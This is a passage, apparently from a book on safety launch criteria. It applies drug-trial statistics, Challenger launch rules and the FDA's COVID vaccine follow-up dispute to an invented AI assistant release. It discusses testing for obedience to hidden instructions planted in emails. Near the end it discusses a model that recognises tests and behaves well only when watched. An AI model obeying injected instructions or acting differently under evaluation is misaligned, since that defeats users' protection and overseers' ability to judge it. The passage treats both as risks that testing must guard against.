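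The usual remedy is a residual clause, which covers whatever the list leaves out. The "Good Sense Rule" in the National Academies appendix requires the weather officer to report any other hazardous condition to the launch director, even when no constraint is violated, and the launch director may then hold the countdown. The 2023 standard has a similar clause for lightning. If the weather team finds a hazard that the rules don't cover, it reports the hazard to the final approval authority, who decides whether it would endanger the vehicle and must not launch if it would.

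Neither clause lets the weather officer stop a launch by herself when every listed rule is satisfied. She must instead raise her concern with someone who must then decide. That duty is still valuable. On the night before Challenger's launch, Mulloy kept the O-ring dispute at his own level because it violated no launch commit criterion. Under a Good Sense Rule for hardware, that would not have been a reason to keep quiet, and Gene Thomas, the launch director, would have heard about the cold joints. The clause leaves the judgement to people but specifies who must hear the objection and what they must decide.

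A refusal on these grounds is much easier to reverse than one based on a listed criterion. The launch director can overrule the officer without a waiver if he concludes that the hazard isn't real, and he may be under the same pressure as everybody else. The officer also has to persuade him on the spot, without being able to point to a trigger the director accepted months earlier.

An organisation can give the reviewer more than this without handing her an unlimited veto. For example:

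A launch can meet every listed criterion and still be unsafe. If the reviewer finds a serious hazard that the list does not cover, she may stop the launch for 48 hours by stating the hazard, the evidence for it and the evidence that would remove her objection. Someone who is not responsible for the launch date then decides, in writing, whether the refusal continues.

The statement gives her objection most of the parts of a criterion. Thiokol's engineers could have filled it in that evening by writing that cold rings may fail to seal, that the worst blow-by came at 53°F, and that warmer weather or a successful cold test would settle the matter. Cecil Houston expected warmer weather within two days, so a 48-hour stop might have been enough.

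A project team can wait out the 48-hour limit, and if the hazard doesn't pass with the weather, the outcome then depends entirely on the person who decides. If a reviewer uses the clause for every launch, people will also start treating it as a routine delay. The strength of a residual refusal therefore depends partly on how rarely she needs it, which is a reason to move each hazard onto the main list once somebody has understood it.

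Waymo often introduces a new criterion for information only, and senior staff decide later whether it should count in the formal review. For cold weather, the shuttle rules NASA proposed in 1988 barred a launch if the air had been below 37°F for more than 30 minutes in a wind of at least five knots, or below 47°F in calmer air. Later NASA rules also specified that the readings had to be five-minute averages from the launch weather officer.

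## Setting thresholds and test sizes

Engineers have to estimate an AI model's failure rate from a sample of test runs, whereas a weather officer can read a thermometer and compare it with the limit. Another sample of runs would give a different figure, so a criterion such as "no more than 1% of runs may fail" leaves plenty to argue about on launch day unless it also fixes the number of runs and the allowance for chance.

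An invented release shows how to set thresholds and test sizes. A company plans to replace its assistant Plover 3, which works in customers' files and email, with Plover 4. The company's reviewer worries that the new assistant might delete files nobody asked it to touch, or obey malicious instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email. The company wants such deletions to be rare. Plover 3 obeys 2% of hidden instructions, and the company wants Plover 4 to be no worse.

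### Rare enough

Suppose testers give Plover 4 300 file tasks and it makes no unwanted deletions. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound on the failure rate the *rule of three*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect.

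After 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, so the runs don't support a claim of any lower rate. A model that deletes files in one of every 200 tasks, on average, would still have a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure.

Whether 1% is good enough depends on how many tasks customers set. At 100,000 file tasks a day, it could mean 1,000 unwanted deletions a day. Suppose the company's support staff could restore files for at most 200 customers a day. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises leaving a margin of safety for errors in the estimates, so the company sets its limit at 100 deletions a day, or 0.1%. Showing that the system meets this limit takes 3,000 clean runs.

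Demanding a perfect score also blocks good models. A model that deletes files once in 10,000 tasks, a tenth of the allowed rate, would have a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 runs. A longer test that tolerates a few failures is fairer, and the criteria sheet for Plover 4 uses one.

AI developers seldom publish limits of this kind. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they mostly use capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of skill but do not specify how likely or severe the harm would be. xAI, the developer of Grok, is an exception. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its deployment limits, which required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK.

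Those numbers are easier to check than "acceptable risk", but the quoted text gives no sample size. If a model answered 4 of 100 restricted questions, its measured rate of 4% would be under the limit, but its true rate could be almost 9%. The framework also said that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks a benchmark had identified, so a manager could accept the benchmark result and launch anyway.

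### No worse than the last version

Attacking each model 1,000 times with hidden instructions could easily fail to show that Plover 4 is worse than Plover 3. If their true failure rates were 3% and 2%, an ordinary one-sided significance test would miss the difference about 58% of the time, and a smaller test would miss it more often. Whenever the test missed it, managers would hear that testers had found no significant increase.

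A *non-inferiority test* puts the burden of proof on the new version. Drafters choose the largest worsening they would accept, called the margin, and the new version passes only if the data rule out anything worse. Drug researchers use these tests for treatments that may work slightly less well but have fewer side effects or simpler doses. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) explains that the researcher calculates a confidence interval for the difference between the treatments and checks whether its unfavourable end is inside the margin. If the interval includes both no change and an unacceptable worsening, the result is inconclusive.

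Plover's drafters choose a margin of 0.5 percentage points, so a true rate of 2.5% would be too high. They want at most a 5% chance of passing a model at that rate, and a 90% chance of passing one that is exactly as good as Plover 3. The usual approximate formula for the number of runs per model is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d².

Here z₁ is 1.645, the value of the normal distribution that corresponds to a one-sided 5% error, and z₂ is 1.282, which corresponds to 90% power. Both failure rates, p₁ and p₂, are 0.02, and the margin d is 0.005. So

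n = 2.927² × 0.0392 / 0.000025 ≈ 13,400.

The company needs about 13,400 runs for each model. Statistical programs use slightly different approximations, so the sample sizes they give can differ. In an example in *artbin*, a description of one such program, the program gives 457 patients per group, while this formula gives 445. The criteria should specify the method so that nobody can choose a more convenient one later.

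With 1,000 runs per model, the standard error of the difference is about 0.63 points. Even if each model failed 20 times, Plover 4 could be 1.03 points worse, which is twice the margin. To pass, it would have to fail about 15 times or fewer against Plover 3's 20, and an equally good model would do that only about one time in five. A test of this size is still useful as an alarm during development, because it would detect a doubling of the failure rate to 4% about five times in six.

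Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated both kinds of test on a model that was slightly worse than the permitted limit in one category of use, with 512 examples per category. The test that allowed release unless harm was detected let the model through 92.7% of the time with one category and 99.7% with 32. The second figure is higher because the test corrected for 32 comparisons by requiring stronger evidence of harm in each. A non-inferiority test let the model through in fewer than 3% of trials in both cases. The model was only slightly over the limit, so releasing it would have done little damage, but a team relying on the first test would have had almost no protection at the limit it had set.

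The stricter test can easily block every candidate. Zhang and colleagues also trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and tried to certify updated versions. Every candidate failed, including updates that improved average accuracy, because there were only 35 to 37 test examples per digit. If Plover 4 had to pass separately in ten languages, a good model with a 90% chance of passing in each would pass all ten only 35% of the time, assuming the results were independent. Managers will soon stop respecting a test like that, so drafters should calculate beforehand how often a good model would fail.

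Testing both models with the same attacks reduces the number of attacks needed. An attack that works on one model often works on the other, so the measured difference between them varies less than it would with separate sets of attacks. If the correlation between their results were 0.5, the company would need about 6,700 attacks instead of 13,400.

### Choosing the margin

Widening the margin to one point would cut the test to about 3,400 runs per model. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of drug trials, suggests that researchers may choose wide margins to avoid the time and cost of huge trials. A margin based on an estimate of harm is easier to defend. *Superiority and non-inferiority* recommends the smallest difference that would matter, based on what experts and patients think. If Plover's customers receive 200,000 malicious emails a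 month, half a point means 1,000 more successful attacks a month. The company can decide in advance whether it would accept that in return for a better assistant.

An increase of half a percentage point on a base of 2% is a relative increase of 25%. That is close to the median of 20% in *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials*, but the similarity is little reassurance, because the victim of an email attack gets no benefit in return, such as the reduced side effects a patient may get.

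Small losses also add up. If each new Plover were worse by the full margin allowed, the failure rate would double from 2% to 4% in four releases, even though every release had passed. Schumi and Wittes call the same problem in drug trials *biocreep*. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with a fixed reference, or keeping a running budget for the total loss. Either would have made it harder for Mulloy's team to raise the permitted O-ring erosion one flight at a time.

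The reference needs a name and a date. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found that developers who judge "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to a baseline, use different baselines. If Plover 4 looks worse than Plover 3, someone may propose comparing it with a competitor's model instead.

### Testing until the result is green

Suppose Plover 4's true failure rate is 2.5%, which gives it a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the team runs the test up to five times with new attacks each time and stops at the first pass, the chance of passing rises to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. This holds even if each test is sound and the team sincerely believes that something odd happened in any failed runs it discards.

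Testing several versions of a model has the same effect. In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a developer had 100 harmful candidates and could release any that passed a test with a 5% error rate. A harmful model got through 97.5% of the time. Choosing one candidate on separate development data, then testing it once, kept the error rate near 5%.

The simplest fix is to limit the number of attempts and divide the permitted error between them. Five attempts with a 1% error each keep the total just under 5%, but each attempt then needs about 20,400 runs per model. If nobody has changed the model between tests, it is better to pool all the results, so that a lucky fifth test is only a fifth of the evidence. Pooling suits a failure rate because the rate is an average, but it would be wrong to use pooling to discount a single run that exposed a catastrophic fault.

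Drug makers have faced this problem for decades. A US court told Barr Laboratories that it could not "test into compliance" by repeating a failed test until the product passed. Some retests are legitimate, such as one after a server crashes halfway through a run. The criteria should list the valid reasons for a retest beforehand, and whoever cancels a run should do so before seeing its result.

A team may also want to look at the results partway through, because a very good or very bad model doesn't need the full test. Repeated looks raise the false-pass rate unless the test corrects for them. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that a nominal 5% error rate rose above 8% with two looks and above 11% with four.

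Sequential boundaries solve this by requiring stronger evidence at early looks. The *O'Brien-Fleming boundary*, common in clinical trials, starts very strict and ends close to the ordinary standard. For example, the protocol of *Antiretroviral effect of lovastatin on HIV-1-infected individuals without highly active antiretroviral therapy* required a significance level of 0.0006 at the first look, 0.0151 at the second and 0.0471 at the end.

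For Plover 4, with one look halfway and a 5% overall error rate, the result must be better than the margin by 2.37 standard errors at the first look or 1.68 at the end, compared with 1.645 for a single test. The extra look raises the maximum number of runs by only 1% or 2%, to about 13,600 per model.

### How trial boards use their boundaries

Many large clinical trials have a *data monitoring committee*, a group of experts who see the results while the trial is running. Before the committee sees any comparative results, it and the trial's sponsor agree on the statistical boundaries for stopping the trial. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, tells researchers to state these "stopping guidelines" and who will make the final decision.

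Stopping boundaries in clinical trials are usually guidelines because each boundary covers only one measure. FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) gives the example of a trial that crosses the boundary for effectiveness just as new safety concerns about the drug appear. The monitoring committee would usually recommend stopping when a trial crosses a boundary, but it may recommend continuing. Its recommendation is only advice, and FDA's 2024 draft guidance confirms that the sponsor makes the final decision.

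A reviewer may refuse to launch a model that has passed its tests if she finds another problem, but nobody should treat a model as having passed when it hasn't met the threshold. Similar reasoning applies to stopping a clinical trial. If a committee lets a trial continue after the drug has crossed the boundary for benefit, the error rate is still under control. If it declares success before the drug has reached the boundary, the error-rate calculation no longer holds, and the FDA warns that the results may be hard to interpret.

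The FDA also thinks that stopping a trial early should usually require less evidence of harm than of benefit. A release test can apply the same principle by requiring less evidence to refuse a launch early than to approve it early.

### Between a pass and a refusal

If the criteria don't say what happens to results between those two boundaries, managers will probably meet and vote. With the launch a few days away, they will tend to vote to launch, much as Liang's students were lenient about a narrow miss.

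Under a better rule, a grey-zone result automatically triggers a fixed number of new runs, and the combined results are judged against a fixed standard. The reviewer then doesn't have to defend a refusal on thin evidence, and the managers know how long the delay will last. If the evidence is still unclear after the last planned run, the launch stops, because otherwise the team could keep testing until it passed by chance or go back to holding a vote.

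### What each mistake costs

The 5% and 90% in the calculation are conventions, and on launch day somebody may ask why the company should accept them. The company can answer by estimating how bad each kind of mistake would be. A *false pass* releases a model that is too dangerous, and a *false block* delays an acceptable one.

For Plover, we assume that 20% of candidates have a failure rate of 2.5% and the rest match Plover 3 at 2%. A false pass carries a loss of 100 units, and a correct decision carries none. The table shows the rule with the lowest expected loss for each of three values of the loss from a false block, with 13,400 runs per model.

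| Cost of a false block | Extra failures allowed over Plover 3 | Chance of a false pass | Chance of a false block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.6% | 40% |
| 5 | 20 | 2.5% | 20% |
| 20 | 31 | 7% | 9% |

The company should block even models that look almost as good as Plover 3 when delay does little harm, and accept more risk when delay does a lot. A 5% chance of a false pass corresponds to a delay harm of about 12, so a company that adopts this convention acts as if releasing a bad model were roughly eight times as harmful as delaying a good one.

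The company should fix the cost of delay when it sets the threshold. Otherwise, a manager could use the same table to loosen the threshold at the last moment, when the company has booked advertising and promised dates to customers and delay has become more costly. As on the flood plain, loosening the threshold because of such promises would encourage managers to make more of them. When the company sets the threshold, it can also set a separate one for urgent releases, such as a fix for a serious security hole.

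### What the formulas assume

These calculations treat each run as an independent sample of what customers will do. Testers often break this assumption by repeating tasks. Repeats tend to succeed or fail together, so ten runs of one task give less information than single runs of ten tasks. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction, the *design effect*, as 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of repeats per task and ρ is the correlation between them. If Plover's 300 clean runs were really 30 tasks repeated ten times, with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 5.5. The 300 runs would then count as about 55 independent runs (300 ÷ 5.5) and would support only a claim of "below 5.5%".

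The error can be larger than that. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing model evaluations, reports that correctly calculated standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones. A threefold increase reduces precision as much as losing eight ninths of the runs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that the usual normal approximation also fails on small tests. In its simulations of related groups of questions, only a method that modelled the groups gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

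Drafters also need to say which tasks the result is meant to cover. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed set but not on the wider one. A launch criterion for hidden instructions needs the wider measure because attackers won't limit themselves to the instructions the company tested.

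Even the wider measure helps only if the test resembles real use. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends testing under conditions close to actual use and checking automated grading against human judgement. The guidance mainly concerns tests of capability, but grading matters just as much for Plover. If an automated grader missed half of the successful attacks, true failure rates of 4% and 5% would appear as 2% and 2.5%, so a one-point increase would look like half a point. Schumi and Wittes warn that careless work generally makes non-inferiority easier to show, because it hides differences.

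The hardest assumption to check is that the model behaves the same way when someone is testing it. Suppose Plover 4 recognised 60% of the tests and behaved perfectly in those. Then only 1,600 of 4,000 clean runs would be informative, and the upper bound would be 0.19% instead of 0.075%. If it recognised every test, no number of runs would help. Testers can replay real tasks with customers' permission and discard runs in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test. Neither method detects a model that recognises the test without writing it down, so the reviewer also needs evidence from outside the test.

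### A criteria sheet for Plover 4

Every count on the sheet for the invented release comes from a calculation. The sheet omits the parts of a criterion that need no arithmetic, such as who declares the result.

| | Unwanted deletions | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Below 0.1% of file tasks | Less than 0.5 points worse than Plover 3 |
| First stage | 4,000 tasks | 7,000 attacks on each model |
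| Pass | No deletions | At least 7 fewer failures than Plover 3 |
| Refuse | 3 or more deletions | At least 35 more failures than Plover 3 |
| Grey zone | 1 or 2 deletions: run 4,000 new tasks | Anything in between: run 7,000 new attacks on each model |
| Pass after both stages | At most 3 deletions in total | At most 27 more failures than Plover 3 in total |
| Any other final result | Refuse | Refuse |

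The following rules apply to both tests:

- Plover 4 must pass both.
- The reference is Plover 3 as customers use it on the day the company signs the sheet.
- Each run uses a different task or attack, and repeats don't count.
- A missing result counts as a failure for Plover 4 and a success for Plover 3.
- If engineers repair Plover 4 after a refusal, it gets one more attempt, on new tasks, with the counts recalculated for a 2% false-pass rate.

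A model at either limit has slightly less than a 5% chance of passing the test for that limit on the first attempt. A model that deletes files once in 10,000 tasks and matches Plover 3 on hidden instructions has about an 87% chance of passing both tests. The counts for hidden instructions assume that Plover 3 still fails about 2% of the time, so the company would have to recalculate them if testers found a very different rate.

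Now suppose the first stage goes well. Plover 4 deletes nothing in 4,000 tasks and obeys 129 hidden instructions, 12 fewer than Plover 3's 141. It passes both tests, so the reviewer has no grounds to refuse the launch under this sheet.

In a less clear case, Plover 4 makes one unwanted deletion and obeys 150 hidden instructions against 138. Both results are in the grey zone, so the testers start the second stage without a meeting. After all the runs, Plover 4 has made two deletions in 8,000 tasks and obeyed 296 instructions against 279. The difference is 17, so Plover 4 passes, but later than planned.

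Managers would find a refusal hardest to accept when the measured increase is smaller than the margin. Suppose Plover 4 deletes nothing but finishes the second stage with 322 failures against 283, which is 39 more in 14,000 attacks, or an increase of 0.28 points. The project manager points out that the margin is 0.5. But the true increase could plausibly be as high as 0.57 points, so the test has not ruled out an unacceptable one. The reviewer therefore refuses, and she can point to the 27 on the sheet, which the manager signed before anyone had run a test.

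## Fixing the evidence and the timetable before the launch date

The criteria sheet for Plover 4 specifies how many tests the assistant must pass, but it sets aside no time to review the results. Suppose the last of the 14,000 attacks finishes at midnight on Thursday, and the company has announced the launch for nine on Friday morning. The counts are within the limits, so the release meets every criterion. But nobody has checked whether the automated grader missed successful attacks, or whether engineers changed the model during testing. A condition such as "the reviewer has examined the test report" is even weaker, because a tired reviewer can meet it in an hour.

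The reviewer usually works last, so every earlier delay shortens her time, even if nobody intends it. If the plan gives her ten working days and testing finishes eight days late, she has two days left unless the launch date moves. OpenAI's compressed testing of a new model in 2024 followed this pattern.

Some harms also take time to appear. Plover 4 might misfile documents that customers look for only at the end of the month. Running 4,000 tasks in an afternoon wouldn't reveal that, but a month of use by the company's own staff might. Drafters may therefore need to set a *minimum observation period*, during which people watch for harm, as well as a minimum time for the reviewer to study the complete evidence.

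If the team makes late changes, the reviewer may approve a version that nobody tested. A *freeze* prevents this by barring changes once final testing begins, unless the team repeats the affected tests. But known bugs then stay in the product longer, and teams may rush in half-finished features just before the freeze.

A company can also define the launch date as a number of days after the evidence is complete, so that late evidence delays the launch instead of shortening the review. Customers and advertisers dislike this, but the company can announce a season and name the day once the reviewer has finished. Finally, it can publish its criteria before it knows the results, which makes it harder to relax them quietly afterwards. In autumn 2020, with a presidential election as the deadline, the FDA relied on an observation period and on publishing its criteria.

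### Two months of follow-up

An emergency use authorisation lets Americans use a medical product that the FDA has not fully approved. The legal test is loose. The FDA's *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (2020) explains that the agency must find, among other things, that the product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. But a COVID-19 vaccine would go to millions of healthy people, so the FDA wanted at least one large, well-designed trial that showed safety and efficacy "in a clear and compelling manner".

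The FDA's most contested demand was a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose, so at least half of the participants had to reach two months. Pharmaceutical Executive (2020) lists other requirements, including safety data on more than 3,000 vaccinated people. By the rule of three, if none of 3,000 people has a particular side effect, its rate is probably below one in 1,000. KUNC (2020) reported that the agency also wanted at least five severe cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group. Animal studies of earlier coronavirus vaccines had raised fears that vaccination could make a later infection worse. If a vaccine had no effect on severe disease and the two groups were equally large, there would be a one in 32 chance that the first five severe cases would all be in the placebo group.

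The choice of two months was partly a judgement. FDA officials told the White House they needed the time to identify side effects and check that protection lasted, according to The New York Times. A senior administration official said the White House saw "no clinical or medical reason" for the requirement, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *White House blocks updated FDA guidelines on vaccine approval*. Some of the FDA's outside advisers thought two months might be too short, Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccines* reported after their October meeting.

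Nobody disputed that Pfizer and its partner BioNTech could not meet the rule by the election on 3 November. They began their large trial on 27 July and gave the two doses three weeks apart. To reach a median of 60 days after the second dose by election day, they would have had to give half of the participants their first dose by 14 August, less than three weeks into the trial, and their second by 4 September. The companies were still recruiting in the autumn.

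A company can raise the median follow-up by leaving the newest volunteers out of the analysis, so anyone who copies the rule should say in advance which volunteers will be counted.

### The White House and the appendix

In early September the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, and its head of vaccines, Peter Marks, said publicly that new guidance was coming. Newspapers soon reported the two-month figure, according to RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020). The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a House panel with a Democratic majority, later reconstructed the dispute from emails and an interview with Hahn.

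The FDA sent a draft to the health department and the White House that month. From about mid-September, Alex Azar, the health secretary, and two of his aides questioned the agency repeatedly about the timeline and the scientific reasons. Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, and other officials objected to the 60 days. On 23 September President Trump told reporters, "We may or may not approve it", and suggested the guidance was a political move. Six days later Marks warned Hahn that the uncertainty was "creating more problems than a decision one way or the other".

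The White House could hold up even non-binding guidance, partly because of a 2019 executive order. But the FDA had to publish papers for its vaccine advisory committee's meeting on 22 October. It posted them on 6 October with an appendix summarising what it had already told vaccine makers, including the two months of follow-up. Hahn told the Select Subcommittee that he informed the White House but did not ask permission. Later that day Meadows called to say that the formal guidance was approved.

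Two administration officials told KUNC that nobody had blocked the guidance and that its review had finished. That is hard to believe, because a senior official had confirmed the block to reporters the evening before.

Nine vaccine makers had already pledged publicly, on 8 September, to seek authorisation only after a large trial had shown safety and efficacy to the standard regulators required. The pledge named no follow-up period, but it made it awkward for a company to ignore the one the FDA then set. According to Fierce Pharma, Moderna agreed to wait until late November at the earliest, and a group of outside experts urged Pfizer to wait too.

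Pfizer announced strong early results on 9 November, six days after the election. It applied for authorisation on 20 November, once it had the two months of safety data, and Moderna applied ten days later. The FDA authorised both vaccines in December.

### What made the rule hold

The written criterion was weak on its own. The formal document, FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), is headed "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations", so the agency could legally have authorised a vaccine with less follow-up. The number still helped because anyone could check whether it had been met. If the criterion had only required "adequate follow-up", officials could have claimed that five weeks was enough.

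The FDA had given way six weeks earlier in a case where it had no such number. National Institutes of Health officials thought there was too little evidence that convalescent plasma, taken from the blood of recovered patients, helped people with COVID-19. Trump accused the FDA of belonging to the "deep state". On 22 August Hahn called him to say that a decision was close or already made, and the agency authorised plasma the next day, on the eve of the Republican convention. Hahn then misstated the data at a press conference and had to apologise.

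This comparison supports written criteria, but the two cases differed in other ways. Plasma was a treatment for people already ill, so the FDA had more reason to accept a risk. The embarrassment over plasma may also have made Hahn more stubborn about vaccines.

Another case from that summer shows that a refusal can stand without a preset number. In June, the FDA withdrew its authorisation of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug. Peter Navarro, a White House adviser, and his associate Steven Hatfill then worked with a hospital system on a request to restore it, which the agency refused in August. By then the FDA had evidence that the drug didn't work. With the vaccines, it had no evidence of harm but too little evidence of safety, and the two-month rule made that a recognised reason to wait.

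Publicity probably mattered more than the wording. Hahn told the Select Subcommittee that he had resisted changes because the press would report them and confidence in vaccines would fall further. His reasoning is close to Lohmann's account of audiences that punish a breach. He was speaking afterward and had good reason to present himself as the agency's defender, and Stars and Stripes (2022) quotes him saying he "totally supported the science". But the timing supports his account, since a stalemate of several weeks ended within hours after the appendix appeared.

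The vaccine makers may have mattered most. Meadows had reportedly told a senator that he would ask Azar to issue whatever approval he could for hydroxychloroquine, so bypassing the FDA was at least conceivable. But officials could hardly authorise a vaccine while its maker withheld the application and the data. The makers also needed the public to trust their products, so they had reason to welcome a strict standard that applied equally to their competitors. Few reviewers can expect this kind of support from a project team.

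Companies might not have applied before the election anyway. Moncef Slaoui, who helped run the government's vaccine programme, had urged makers not to apply until they had plenty of doses, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Sets Stringent Vaccine Approval Standards After White House Reverses Its Block*. Pfizer had also dropped its earliest planned look at the data after talking to the FDA, so it had no efficacy result on election day. The clearest effect of the two-month rule is therefore Pfizer's 11-day wait to apply after announcing its results. Even a wait that short can do harm in a pandemic, though the companies had few doses to distribute at first.

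### How deadlines affect drug reviewers

In the vaccine case, politicians set the deadline. The FDA's ordinary drug reviews provide statistical evidence of how deadlines affect reviewers who have a strong veto and detailed grounds for refusal, and who do not bear the burden of proof.

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In return, the FDA has promised to finish nine out of ten reviews on time. The deadline is six months for priority drugs. For other drugs, it was 12 months at first and ten after 1997. If the FDA misses these targets, it risks losing tens of millions of dollars for staff.

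Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved just before FDA review deadlines had more safety problems later. Clark Nardinelli and two FDA colleagues challenged the finding in the same journal, and Carpenter's team published a correction. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a 2012 follow-up by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, uses more years of data and is a better guide to the size of the effect.

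The follow-up studied when the FDA approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. Once the deadlines existed, the FDA was about eight times as likely to approve a pending priority drug in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the chance then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth month. There was no such peak before 1992.

To assess safety, Carpenter and colleagues looked at 337 drugs approved after the deadlines began. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning (the FDA's most serious label warning) and 6.92 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. The second figure is less precise than it looks because the FDA rarely withdraws drugs. The researchers suspected that rushed reviewers paid too little attention to labels and warnings, which the agency settles near the end of a review.

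Another possible explanation is that easy drugs are approved early, while doubtful ones take until the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule this out by adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and its priority status. They also compared the drugs with ones the FDA had approved after similar review times before it had deadlines, and the pattern remained. But they could not adjust for reviewers' unquantified doubts about particular drugs.

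Later studies disagree. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs and biological treatments approved from 2001 to 2010 for a median of 11.7 years. Near-deadline approvals had 1.90 times the rate of later safety events (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05), according to their abstract, reprinted by katheride in *Hot Topics*. Products the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others. So short reviews are not dangerous in themselves, and the result fits the idea that easy cases finish early.

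Mezher (2017), in *FDA Officials*, reported that FDA staff studied more than 200 drugs and found that closeness to the deadline did not predict later boxed warnings or withdrawals. But their sample had only 30 such warnings and 11 withdrawals, so they could have missed a real effect. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, compared drugs approved before and after 1992 and found no significant change in boxed warnings. That is some reassurance about the fee programme as a whole, which also paid for more reviewers, but it provides little evidence about drugs approved in the last weeks before a deadline.

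Taken together, these studies make it likely that near-deadline approvals turn out worse, but less certain that haste is the reason.

### Deadlines that nobody set

Reviewers also hurry before dates that have no official importance. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers 3,312 drug approvals in the United States and 4,871 in Europe and Asia. December accounted for 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% elsewhere, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and the week before Lunar New Year in Asia.

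Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs. The estimate was more certain for the European reports than for the American ones, where its statistical significance was borderline. The difference was larger in years when December was unusually busy.

Counts of reports are a rough measure of safety because popular drugs generate more reports. Cohen and colleagues adjusted for market size in the American data and still found the difference. They also checked whether companies timed risky applications to fall due in December, and found that drugs due then were no worse. December's drugs were also no more novel than others. These checks make haste a more plausible explanation, although regulators may still leave difficult cases to the end of the year for reasons missing from the data.

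The researchers estimated the harm at 1,400 or more deaths a year, but the figure is very rough. They multiplied 77 December drugs by 1,200 reports each, took 20% of the total, and assumed that 7.6% of those reports were deaths caused by hasty review. A report does not prove that the drug caused the harm. They also could not measure how many patients benefited from getting a drug sooner.

Haste leads reviewers to approve, even though they could also clear their desks by refusing everything. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because people notice how many drugs an agency approves, while a refusal brings immediate complaints and nobody sees the harm it prevented. Reviewers in a company are in much the same position, so they might approve too readily in the last week of a quarter even if no manager pressures them.

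Cohen and colleagues propose that regulators cap each month's approvals at twice the average of the previous 11 months, or review again in January the drugs they approved in a year-end rush. A second review works for drugs because sales can wait a few weeks. A company could also review a software release twice, as long as it finishes the second review before customers get the product.

### Starting the clock

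The review period for a launch should begin when the reviewer has all the evidence on an agreed list. If it begins when the project team sends its first document, the team can use up her time by sending the important results last. She needs a day or two to check that the file is complete, and she should name anything missing straight away, so that she can't reject it as incomplete at the end. If important new results arrive later, the review deadline should move back. The FDA, for example, can extend a drug review by three months when a company submits a major amendment.

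The list of required evidence also needs to be finite, like the FDA's list of required tests. Otherwise, a cautious reviewer could keep adding to it and prevent the review clock from ever starting.

### When the reviewer runs out of time

Whoever sets the timetable has to specify whether a launch can go ahead if reviewers haven't responded by the deadline. At the FDA, the answer depends on the stage. A company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after submitting its plan unless the agency objects, but it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it, however long that takes. The stricter rule for sales makes sense because they expose the public to the drug, rather than the small number of closely watched volunteers in an early trial.

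Suppose a reviewer finishes 90 of 100 reviews on time. If a missed deadline counts as approval, the other ten products launch without a decision. They are probably riskier than average, because difficult cases take longest. This rule also rewards teams for slowing her down with confusing files. If a launch could do serious or irreversible harm, a missed deadline should therefore count as a refusal.

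That default has its own weakness because it lets a reviewer block a launch by doing nothing, without giving a reason. If she misses her date, she should have to tell the decision owner and the board's safety committee what is unfinished and how long it will take. They can give her more staff or bring in another independent reviewer, but the launch waits in the meantime.

### Repeating tests after a change

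A total freeze is rarely practical, so drafters should decide beforehand which changes require which tests. For Plover 4 the list might look like this:

| Change after final testing starts | Tests to repeat | Reviewer's clock |
|---|---|---|
| Further training, or new standing instructions to the model | Both tests in full, on new tasks | Starts again |
| New filter for incoming email | Hidden instructions in full | Starts again |
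| New colours on the settings page | None | Keeps running |
| Twice as many customers at launch | None, but the company recalculates the deletion limit | Stops until the reviewer accepts the new limit |

If the number of customers doubles, the old limit becomes too loose even though the model hasn't changed. At 200,000 file tasks a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 200 unwanted deletions a day. That is the most the support staff can repair, so the company would have no margin of safety left.

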